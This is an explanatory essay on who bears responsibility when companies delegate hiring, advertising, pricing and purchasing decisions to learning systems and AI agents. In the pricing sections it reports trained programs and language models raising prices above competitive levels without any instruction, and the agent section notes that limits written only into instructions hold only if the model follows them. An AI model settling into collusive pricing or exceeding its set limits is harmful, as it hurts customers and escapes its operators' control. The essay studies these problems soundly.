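# Delegated AI Decisions in Large Companies and the Responsibility Gap

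## Handing company decisions to systems that learn from data

Large companies increasingly let software make decisions that employees used to make, such as which applicants to interview or whether to pay an insurance claim. Much of this software learns from data, and no employee makes the individual decisions. Philosophers have argued for two decades over who, if anyone, is responsible when one of those decisions wrongs someone.

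In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, the philosopher Eva Schmidt describes a large company whose personnel department has fully automated its recruitment. A system receives every application and discards those it classes as unsuitable without a recruiter seeing them. It discards a Black woman's application because of the combination of her race and gender. The developers had tested the system for discriminatory decisions and found none. A trusted independent organisation had certified it as free of bias, and the company had relied on the certificate. If a prejudiced recruiter had discarded the application, the applicant could have blamed the recruiter, or sued the recruiter or the company, but in this case no person made the discriminatory choice.

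A system can pass tests run in good faith and still discriminate. Suppose 1,000 people apply: 20 Black women, 180 Black men, 380 white women and 420 white men. The system shortlists 30% of every group except Black women, of whom it shortlists 10%, or two people. A comparison by race shows that 28% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants were shortlisted. By gender, the figures are 29% for women and 30% for men. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, yet Black women are shortlisted at a third of the rate of everyone else. Testing race and gender together would reveal the gap, though the evidence would come from only 20 Black women. With ten yes-or-no traits, there would be 1,024 combinations to test, which is more than the number of applicants.

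### Learning systems and delegated decisions

The recruitment program is a learning system, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A bank could automate its loans with an ordinary program that collects the applicant's details, orders a credit report and approves anyone whose score is above a set figure. Somebody at the bank chose that figure and can explain why. The philosopher Trystan Goetze observes in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, published on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, that this procedure could be essentially the same whether a person or a computer carried it out.

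Developers give a learning system past examples, such as old job applications with a record of who was hired. Training then adjusts the program until its outputs fit those examples, without anyone writing the decision rule. The resulting mathematics may be so complicated that even specialists cannot explain a given output. If the recruiters who made the earlier decisions were biased, a program that fits those decisions well will tend to reproduce the bias.

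A company delegates a decision when it lets a system make, or largely determine, a choice about a person, a price or an action. Delegation ranges from partial to full automation. For example, a system that ranks 1,000 applicants and shows a recruiter only the top 30 has in effect rejected the other 970, even though the recruiter makes the final choice.

People delegated decisions long before software existed. A head of personnel who employs recruiters has indirect control over their decisions, which means power over the goal, the information they work from, the limits on what they may do and the posts they handle. The recruiters have direct control, which means the power to choose or stop a particular outcome, such as the rejection of an application. When a learning system replaces the recruiters, the head's indirect control may even grow, since changing one setting alters every later decision.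 But no one then has direct control over each rejection, because the recruiters who had it are gone.

Official statistics on AI use give a rough idea of how far companies have gone in handing decisions to systems that learn from data. Across the OECD's mostly rich member countries with data, 52.0% of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 17.4% of small ones (OECD, 2026). In Germany, 73% of large companies used AI in 2026, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (Retail-News, 2026), a trade-press report on figures from the federal statistics office.

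Totals that count any use of AI overstate how many companies delegate decisions to it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a release from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, defines AI to include chatbots as well as systems that make decisions. Fox's *More than 20% of businesses in Ireland used AI in 2025* reports that 35% of large Irish enterprises used AI for data mining that year, and 29% used it to automate workflows or assist in decisions. The 29% figure comes closest to measuring delegated decisions, but it includes both software that advises employees and software that replaces them.

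### When a person is responsible

According to what Goetze calls the received view in analytic philosophy, a person is morally responsible for something only if they meet two conditions. The control condition requires that they could have influenced what happened. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what might happen. "Should have known" covers carelessness, so a driver who never checks the mirror cannot plead ignorance of the cyclist. Anyone who does not meet both conditions has an excuse, which is why few people would blame a driver whose brakes fail without warning a week after a proper service.

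A learning system makes both conditions for responsibility, control and foresight, harder to meet. If no employee has to approve its decisions, nobody has direct control over them, and if its workings are opaque, nobody can predict exactly what it will decide. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that, because of these losses, nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such systems do.

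An obvious reply is that the company chose the system and the developers built it, so both had indirect control, which may be enough to make them responsible. Schmidt accepts this for some cases. A company that bought an untested program would have little excuse. When Volkswagen and Audi admitted responsibility in the emissions scandal in 2018, they admitted failures of supervision, so people in those companies had failed to do something specific that they should have done.

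The recruitment case is designed so that this reply does not apply, since the developers tested the system and the company got outside assurance. Both still had indirect control because either could have kept the system out of use. Any excuse they have must therefore come from the knowledge condition. The number of contributors makes fault even harder to locate, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

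The excuse is open to dispute. Schmidt supports it by saying that algorithmic bias is widespread and that it is unclear whether anyone can always detect it. Managers who knew this could not foresee this particular rejection, but they could foresee that some applicant would probably suffer a similar one, and they went ahead anyway. Whether it is fair to blame them depends largely on how specific their foresight had to be, which the two conditions alone do not settle.

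### What counts as a gap

A responsibility gap arises when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, describes it as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under leading theories and how much firm intuitions support assigning. A gap can therefore be partial. A developer and a purchasing manager may each deserve a little blame for the recruitment system, but their combined blame may still be much less than the wrong seems to warrant.

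A responsibility gap requires more than harm. When a storm destroys a house despite all reasonable precautions, nobody in the debate thinks there is a responsibility gap, even though the owner may want someone to blame. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose definition Da Silva finds plausible, sets three conditions for a gap: something that is at most a minimal agent did the deed, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same would have been responsible. The first condition excludes floods and landslides. The recruitment system easily meets the third, since a recruiter who rejected the applicant for being a Black woman would plainly be to blame. If the system also counts as a minimal agent, whether there is a gap depends on the second condition, and so on whether the developers and managers have good excuses.

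### Four kinds of gap

People want more than someone to blame when they ask who is responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four forms of responsibility and argues that AI can open a gap in each.

Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control. The recruitment case falls under this category. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an avoidable road crash, involving an automated driving system, that no individual could have predicted or prevented. They worry about the effects of such cases as much as the unfairness. People who can count on having an excuse have less reason to take care, victims become less likely to get compensation, and people may blame a scapegoat when their anger has no proper target.

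Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. An ordinary "why?" is enough to invoke it, even without an accusation. Suppose an insurer's system reduces the payout on a claim and the customer calls to ask why, but the employee who answers can only read out the figure. The system's mathematics may be opaque, or so many people may have been involved in the decision that no one person can make sense of it. The supplier may also keep the system's workings secret to guard against industrial espionage and retain its customers. An insurer can therefore have a gap in moral accountability even when the supplier's engineers fully understand the system, and even when the reduced payout was correct.

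Public accountability fits private firms poorly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define it as the duty of public agents, such as politicians and civil servants, to explain their actions to a public forum that can question and judge them. A retailer that lets a system set its prices has no such general duty to citizens. The idea applies more naturally when a company does the state's work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors that could not or would not explain failures in systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

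More companies would qualify under a looser reading of the definition. It comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who wrote only of accountability between an actor and a forum. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci added the word "public" to distinguish it from everyday accountability. The relationship between a bank and a regulator to which it must justify its lending system is much like the one Bovens described, but the bank's duty comes from particular laws and extends only as far as they do.

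Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm. It can fail because people do not see the duty, or because they cannot or will not act on it. *Four Responsibility Gaps* gives an example of the first failure: a manager at an IT firm who sincerely believes that its products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that limiting their effects on privacy or political freedom is somebody else's job. A hypothetical example of the second is a claims manager who suspects that the new system refuses too many valid claims, but has neither the training to check nor the authority to halt it against pressure from superiors.

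Da Silva objects to using one name for all four forms of the responsibility gap. Closing three of them could leave the fourth unchanged. For example, if the company learned to explain its system's outputs, the rejected applicant would find out why she was rejected but still have nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the forms are distinct but connected, so working on one often requires attending to the others.

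For the recruitment case, both views seem right, depending on when the explanation arrives. An explanation given afterwards does not affect the question of blame, but one given to a recruiter before the rejection takes effect changes what the recruiter knew when deciding, and therefore who is culpable. Still, the philosophical dispute over learning systems is mostly about culpability, and Da Silva's narrower use of "responsibility gap" keeps the focus there.

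### A rule from 1979

A page that circulates widely online, apparently from IBM's internal training in 1979, states that a computer can never be held accountable and therefore "must never make a management decision". Its origins are obscure. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, relays an account of someone who found the page among their father's work papers and later lost it in a flood. IBM's corporate archive searched for the presentation several times without success.

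The page's argument depends on an unstated assumption that only the one who makes a decision can answer for it. Without that assumption, the computer's inability to answer for a decision does not mean that nobody can. Goetze, who begins from the same page, accepts that computers cannot answer for decisions, because no existing system has the capacities for control and knowledge that a moral agent needs. The assumption is much easier to doubt than that claim. Parents apologise and make amends for what their children do, and employers pay for their employees' mistakes, even though they did not choose those actions. A company that hands its hiring to a learning system might likewise answer for the rejections, through a manager, through an employee who checks the output, or in its own right as an organisation.

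None of these easily fits the case of the applicant in Schmidt's example. The managers acted on a certificate, no employee saw her application, and it is far from clear what it means to blame an organisation when everyone in it has an excuse. Companies have meanwhile handed decisions to systems without following the 1979 rule, and the worry behind it remains about who answers for a decision that the company made but no person in it chose.

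## How a trained system makes choices nobody in the company made

A company can reject an applicant without any employee choosing to, because people decide some parts of the selection process months in advance and the system's training determines the rest. For example, a retailer might receive 20,000 applications for a trainee scheme but be able to interview only 1,000 people. It could train a system on its recruiters' past choices and let it choose whom to interview.

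### From old files to a rejection

The developers first choose which records to use, such as five years of job applications marked with whether a recruiter invited each person to an interview, and which details to keep from each file. They have no say in what the recruiters decided. The files contain thousands of hurried judgements, good and bad, by people who may since have left.

Somebody then has to choose the outcome the system will predict. The company has no record of who would make a good trainee, so it must use a substitute that it did record. The retailer chooses whether a recruiter invited the applicant. It could have chosen sales figures, or whether a trainee was still there two years later, and each choice would favour different applicants.

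Choosing the wrong outcome to predict can do great damage even when the predictions are accurate. Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, a philosophical paper on errors by learning systems, cite a program that US hospitals and insurers used to allocate healthcare. It estimated patients' risk from their past medical costs. Groups with better access to care and more money to pay for it had higher costs, so the program gave white patients priority over Black patients who were equally ill.

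Next, during training, the program gives each detail in a file a weight, which is a number that determines how much the detail counts. It scores the old applications, compares the scores with what the recruiters did, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the kind of model, the measure of error and when to stop, but they do not set the weights. *Managing Corporations' Risk in Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Chiu and Lim, 2021) treats unpredictable results as the main risk for a company that adopts a learning system, even one that works flawlessly most of the time.

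Chance also affects a model's decisions. Berber and Srećković point out that the same training data in a different order can produce a model that behaves slightly differently. One version could therefore reject an applicant near the cutoff whom an equally accurate version would have selected for an interview. Some systems can also give different outputs for the same input, as Berber and Srećković note, but a typical scoring model, once trained, gives the same file the same score every time.

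The finished model gives each of the 20,000 applications a score, such as 0.31. Nobody at the retailer decides anything at this point. The score estimates how likely the old recruiters would have been to invite the applicant, which is not quite the same as how good the applicant is.

Managers make two choices without having seen any applications. They set the cut-off, and because they have 1,000 interview slots, the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores advance. They also choose what the system does with applicants above and below the cut-off. It could pass near misses to a recruiter, but this retailer has it email a rejection to everyone who doesn't advance.

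The results then go back into the database used to train the next model. The retailer now has 19,000 new entries marked "not invited", which look just like the entries its recruiters used to make. None of the rejected applicants gets an interview that might have shown their score was wrong. Unless the retailer corrects for this, for instance by interviewing a few low scorers chosen at random, its second model will learn partly from the first one's mistakes.

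### A disparity that no single rejection shows

Suppose 12,000 of the applicants belong to group A and 8,000 to group B. The system advances 660 people from group A, or 5.5%, and 340 from group B, or 4.25%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.77. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US agencies set out in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that a selection method may disadvantage a group.

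If group membership made no difference, a gap this wide would turn up by chance less than once in 10,000 such rounds. The gap could still have an innocent cause, such as more people in group A holding a licence the job requires, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination.

A rejected applicant from group B receives the same email as 18,999 other people. If both groups had advanced at the overall rate of 5%, 400 people from group B would have got through, about 60 more than did. Nothing in her file shows whether she, among the 7,660 people rejected from group B, would have been one of those 60. A recruiter who reread it would probably see an ordinary rejection, since 95% of all applicants were rejected. The disparity appears only in the totals, so only a company that records group membership and counts the results by group can see it. The applicants who are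 suing Workday, a supplier of hiring software, likewise rely on a pattern across many rejections.

Moving the cut-off does not repair the ranking. Suppose the retailer doubles its interviews to 2,000, and the second thousand in the ranking consists of 600 people from group A and 400 from group B. The groups' interview rates are now 10.5% and 9.25%, and the ratio rises to 0.88. The retailer passes the four-fifths test, but every applicant has the same rank as before.

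A separate cut-off for each group would change how many people in each group pass, but not their order within the group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. A company that wants a different ranking has to change the records, the outcome the system is trained to predict, or the way it is trained.

### Stand-in variables, opacity and change

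Deleting group membership from the files before training often fails to remove a disparity, because other details, called stand-in variables, carry much of the same information. Suppose people in group B more often have employment gaps, and past recruiters invited few of them. Training will tend to give employment gaps a negative weight, and group B will score lower even though the model has no column for the group. Berber and Srećković mention a hiring program at Amazon that came to favor men after training on the company's earlier hiring.

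The law in many countries covers criteria that stand in for traits such as race, age or sex. In guidance for employers, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch equality body, distinguishes direct selection on such a trait from indirect selection on a criterion that only seems neutral, and both can be unlawful.

In a lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook, 26 employees alleged in July 2026 that the company had used AI and keystroke monitoring to target workers on medical or parental leave for layoffs, according to *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026). *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs* (Curl, 2026) explains that people on leave allegedly got lower scores because they produced less activity for the tools to measure. If that is right, low activity served as a stand-in for being on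 leave, and nobody needed to tell the system who was on leave. A judge refused to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case, according to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026).

Opacity makes stand-ins harder to find, and Berber and Srećković distinguish several sources of it. A neural network, a common kind of learning system, stores weights rather than rules an engineer could read. Information may take some 100 million routes through it, too many for anyone to follow, and even a full trace would not give reasons a person would recognise. A supplier may also keep its code secret, which is the only one of these barriers that someone could decide to remove. Tools that explain opaque models commonly build a simpler model that imitates the original's outputs. They can help an engineer find a bias, but they do not reproduce the calculation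 behind a particular rejection.

Companies have some choice about how opaque their models are. The retailer could use a model with 20 weights, and a manager could then read on one page how much an employment gap lowers an applicant's score. Even with a neural network, the retailer can calculate the ratio of 0.77 without understanding any of the weights, although finding the cause of the disparity is much harder.

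A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. Suppose most applicants start writing their applications with a language model. Polished prose no longer distinguishes the careful applicants whom recruiters liked, but the model still gives it the same weight. Or suppose a large local employer closes, and thousands of capable people apply with a gap in their work history that is unrelated to their ability. In both cases, the company now treats people differently without having made a new decision. Retraining on recent files helps the model keep up, but those files increasingly record the system's own choices.

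### Neutral adverts with skewed audiences

Facebook's advertising shows the same division between what people choose and what they leave to a trained system. An employer advertising a job chooses the text, picture, budget and eligible audience. Facebook's system then determines which eligible people see the advert. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts to test whether this selection could skew the audience without the advertiser's knowledge.

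Each time a space opens on someone's screen, Facebook holds an auction among the adverts eligible for that person. The highest bid need not win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Small differences in this prediction can have large effects. For example, suppose a timber company bids $1 per click on a job advert, and the system predicts a 1.2% chance of a click for men and 0.9% for women. If we ignore the quality score, the advert is worth 1.2 cents when a man is looking and 0.9 cents when a woman is. If the best rival advert is always worth one cent, the job advert wins every auction for men and loses every auction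 for women. Real bids and predictions vary from person to person, which would make the split less extreme.

Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, with five versions of each advert showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. All the adverts ran for the same 24 hours, with the same bidding strategy and eligible audience. The adverts for timber work reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitors reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. The audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% female. Audiences for housing adverts also varied, from 51% to over 72% Black.

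Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the team inferred it from their region. Voter records in North Carolina list each voter's race, and the team used them to build an audience in which the white voters came from one set of regions and the Black voters from another. The team could then work out the racial breakdown from Facebook's count of views in each region. About a tenth of the views came from outside those regions, and the team could not classify them.

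Competition from other advertisers cannot explain the differences between jobs, since all the job adverts faced the same rivals for the same people. However, competition does affect who sees an advert. When the team ran the same advert on daily budgets from $1 to $50, the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% to under 45%, probably because women cost more to reach, so a small budget loses more of the auctions for them.

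Another experiment tested whether viewers' clicks had caused the skew. The team made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, invisible pictures of stereotypically male interests reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for pictures of stereotypically female interests. The visible versions produced nearly the same figures. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's automated classification of the pictures must have been steering the adverts.

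Ali and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to their own adverts, which they set to attract clicks. They also measured who saw a vacancy, not who got the job. Even so, the advertiser had asked for a neutral audience, and nothing suggests that anyone at Facebook had decided to keep timber jobs from women. The skew followed from Facebook's decision to favour adverts it expected people to click on.

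### What regulators and researchers have done since

In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to correct its delivery of housing adverts. Meta introduced the correction in 2023, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). The system compares each group's share of an advert's views with its share of all advert views among people eligible to see that advert. If women account for 60% of the advert's views but 50% of all advert views among eligible people, the gap is 10 points, and the system adjusts bids to narrow it. Meta must keep the gender gap below 10 points for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, and the estimated racial gap below 10 points for 81% of them.

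Imana and colleagues tested the correction by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, with one of each pair labelled as a housing advert to switch the correction on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the gap exceeded 10 points without the correction and fell below 10 with it. With the correction on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In several cases both groups saw less of the advert, so the audience became more balanced without the previously disadvantaged group gaining anything.

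Meta voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit adverts, where it seems to do less. A hair-product advert reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without correction. Labelling it as housing reduced this to 43–44%, but labelling it as employment or credit reduced it only to 55–60%. This evidence is thin because it comes from one advert and three audiences. The target is also flawed because it counts views rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times, which the settlement's measure would treat as perfectly balanced.

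In February 2025 the Dutch equality body ruled that Facebook showed job adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The campaign group Global Witness provided the evidence by paying to advertise real vacancies with neutral words and pictures. In an October 2026 interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, the complainants' lawyer, Berty Bannor, said that Facebook showed adverts for electricians and mechanics mostly to men and adverts for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women. The tests also showed differences by age, but the Dutch body did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

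France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion about sex discrimination in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

The problem occurs on Google as well as Facebook. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google adverts to promote a website for people starting businesses. The agency wanted half of the audience to be women, but through much of 2024 Google delivered the adverts disproportionately to men. The researchers split the budget between campaigns that used Google's gender labels, with a design that also reached users whose gender Google had not inferred and whom advertisers cannot target directly. This reduced the skew but cost somewhat more than an untargeted campaign.

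An employer could not do what the agency did. Corpus and Koenecke note that advertising platforms bar US advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit adverts by demographic group, a rule meant to prevent deliberate discrimination. An employer that discovers a skewed audience for its vacancy therefore depends almost entirely on the platform to correct it. The skew is also hard to measure. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that errors in guessing people's race or gender can make a real skew look smaller than it is, or hide it from an auditor altogether.

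### High prices without an agreement

Pricing is more complicated because a company's system may face rival systems that respond to it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which competing programs set prices and learned from the profits. In the basic version, two firms each choose from 15 prices.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two firms might have charged last time, which makes 225 rows, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 entries estimates the profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. A program usually picks the price with the highest entry in its current row, and sometimes a random price, though less and less often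 as time passes. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × highest entry in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate, 0.15, and δ is the weight given to future profit, 0.95. Suppose the old entry is 5.00, the firm earns 0.34, and the highest entry in the next row is 5.40. The expression in brackets comes to 0.34 + 0.95 × 5.40 = 5.47, so the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.47, or about 5.07. The price has turned out slightly better than expected, so the program will be slightly more likely to charge it again, although the formula contains no instruction to cooperate with anyone.

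In the simulated market, each unit costs 1 to make, and customers choose between two similar products or buy neither. Firm 1's share of customers depends on both prices, p₁ and p₂:

share = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

In the competitive benchmark, both firms charge about 1.47 and each earns about 0.22 per round. Neither can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 from each. At that higher price, separate firms have a reason to undercut each other. A firm that dropped its price to about 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would earn 0.41 that round, and the rival would earn only 0.20.

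Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The result is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In the main experiment it was about 0.85, so each firm earned roughly 0.32 per round. The programs had no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. High prices also emerged with more firms, unequal costs or uncertain demand.

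To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, the pattern economists expect in a human cartel. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found similar price wars in a market where a low price could result from either a rival's move or weak demand.

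Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, doubt that the programs were punishing price cuts. They trained 1,024 pairs in much the same market and also got high prices, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A forced price cut produced the familiar drop and recovery. But a forced price rise also made the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, which is hard to explain as a way to discourage undercutting. They calculated that a program's most profitable departure from the high price would raise its profit by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they learned that such a departure would be more profitable.

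The distinction matters for judging how much control the company has, though it makes no difference to the customer. If high prices result from too little experimentation, somebody chose the setting that produced them and could choose another. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that high prices can also arise without learned threats, when firms estimate demand from a faulty model and then charge whatever price looks best. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reserves the word "collusion" for cases in which several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up, and treats anti-competitive pricing by algorithms as the wider category.

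### From simulated markets to real ones

Critics have two main doubts about applying the pricing experiments to real companies. The first is realism, because the 2025 survey finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. The second is speed, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for two million rounds. That would take 228 years if a shop changed its prices every hour, and almost four years if it changed them every minute.

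A company could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation first, but the programs seem to learn to coordinate with one particular partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs that had not trained together and switched off further learning, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had found that such pairs could partly recover high prices if they kept learning, but only after tens of thousands more rounds.

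Language models weaken the objection about speed, since they start with a good deal of general knowledge about markets. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models such as GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds, again without any instruction to collude. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high prices rose. A manager who writes such instructions therefore has some control over prices, but may not know which phrases affect them.

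The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three fellow economists could not observe which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose at adopting stations that had local competitors, but not at those that had none. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted, and the rise began about a year after they had. That delay would fit gradual learning. However, the study cannot show what the software was doing, and some stations may have adopted it when their margins were about to change anyway.

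The RealPage case in the United States depends much less on what a program learned by itself. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data on their rents and that its software used the data to help them all charge more. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' private data to set current rents, and would train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. If the allegations are right, no landlord needed to choose each flat's rent, but people did choose to pool the data. They had far more control over the outcome than the owners of two separate programs that drift towards high prices.

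### The control that remains

Companies give up direct control over individual outcomes largely by choice. The retailer could pay recruiters to read all 20,000 applications, but then it would have little use for the system. Berber and Srećković quote Matthias making the same point, that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert to control it. A company can still restore direct control over part of the work, for example by having recruiters read the 500 applications just below the cutoff.

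The retailer's indirect control is stronger over aggregate results than over individual ones. By changing the outcome, the records or the training, it could probably bring the two groups' rates much closer together, but it could not say beforehand which people would gain or lose an interview. A pricing manager can likewise cap prices or require more experimentation without knowing what a particular customer will pay on a given day.

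Another company may also hold most of the indirect control. An employer that advertises on Facebook can change its ad's picture and budget, but only Meta can change how the auction predicts clicks.

This control is useful only once somebody measures what the system is doing. Until someone at the retailer calculates the ratio of 0.77, its managers can reduce the disparity but have no particular reason to. If they see the figure and run the same system next year, they will have chosen to keep rejecting people from group B at that rate, even though they will not have chosen to reject any particular applicant.

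## AI agents that carry out whole tasks for a company

The retailer's hiring model produces one number per application, and managers have decided beforehand what to do for each number. Companies now also use AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper on crimes involving such agents, gives the example of an agent that can book a train ticket from Paris to London as well as recommend the best train. A company that delegates such a task also delegates the choice of steps, so its managers may not know in advance what decisions will come up.

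### From an instruction to a finished task

Suppose a purchasing manager at the retailer tells an agent to restock winter gloves at one shop for no more than £2,000. The agent's language model receives this instruction and a list of tools, such as the stock database, a web browser, the ordering system and email. It also receives standing instructions from the model's supplier about what it may do for any customer. Krook describes agents as working under nested instructions from two or more parties.

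The model first writes a short plan and then a tool call, a line of text that requests the shop's glove stock. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result, 12 pairs, to the text the model is working from. The model processes the whole text again and writes another call, which returns the shop's sales, 40 pairs a week. The usual supplier has none, so the model revises the plan and compares two other suppliers. It orders 300 pairs at £6 each and emails the shop manager. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete.

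The manager set the goal and the limit, but nobody at the retailer chose the new supplier or the quantity. The agent arrived at those through steps that depended on what it found along the way. An agent that uses one of ten tools at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of tools, even before counting the different things it could write in each message. A company can test only a tiny fraction of these sequences.

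The decisions of these agents are also harder to check afterwards. The retailer could discover its hiring disparity by comparing thousands of similar decisions. An agent that orders gloves in the morning and answers a complaint in the afternoon may leave a complete log, but few of the entries are similar enough to compare in this way.

### Limits on what an agent can do

A company can set permissions that determine which tools and records an agent can use, cap how much it can spend, and require it to wait for a person's approval before certain kinds of steps. If the company builds these limits into the surrounding software, the software will block a forbidden tool call whatever the model writes, but a limit that exists only in the instructions works only if the model follows it.

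Approving agents' work takes a lot of staff time. If the retailer's agents carry out 500 tasks a day with 40 steps each, checking every step for 30 seconds would take 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. Checking one payment per task would take about four hours. A company that wants to save labour therefore has a strong reason to require approval for only a few kinds of step and let the agents take the rest without it.

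Even a strict limit leaves an agent many choices. A cap of £2,000 per order allows 50 orders of £1,900 in a day, which would cost £95,000. An agent allowed to email suppliers can promise to buy something as well as ask a question. The managers keep indirect control over the agent, but they tend to block only the harms they have thought of.

### Small errors over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to about 90%.

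Real agents do not follow this formula exactly, partly because they can correct their errors. For example, an agent that tests its own code may try again when a test fails. If it repairs four out of every five mistakes, 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises to 82%.

Agents can also compound their errors, because the text a model works from includes its own earlier output. If it misreads 12 pairs of gloves as 12 boxes, every later calculation starts from the wrong number. The 37% figure counts only runs without mistakes, so compounding does not change it, but it does make the other 63% of runs worse. How much worse depends on the step, since a clumsy email does little harm but a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

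In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks from its researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

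Small differences in reliability per step could produce that spread. If every task took 100 independent steps, success rates of 79%, 46% and 25% would mean getting each step right 99.8%, 99.2% and 98.6% of the time. A manager who watched a few steps of each kind of work would hardly notice the difference.

OpenAI's figures may not apply to other companies, because its staff know these systems unusually well and choose which tasks to hand over. But the success rate doubled in seven months, so judgements about what agents can do quickly go out of date. A company that delegates such tasks at a 46% success rate also needs a way to find out which ones failed.

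### A shop run by a language model

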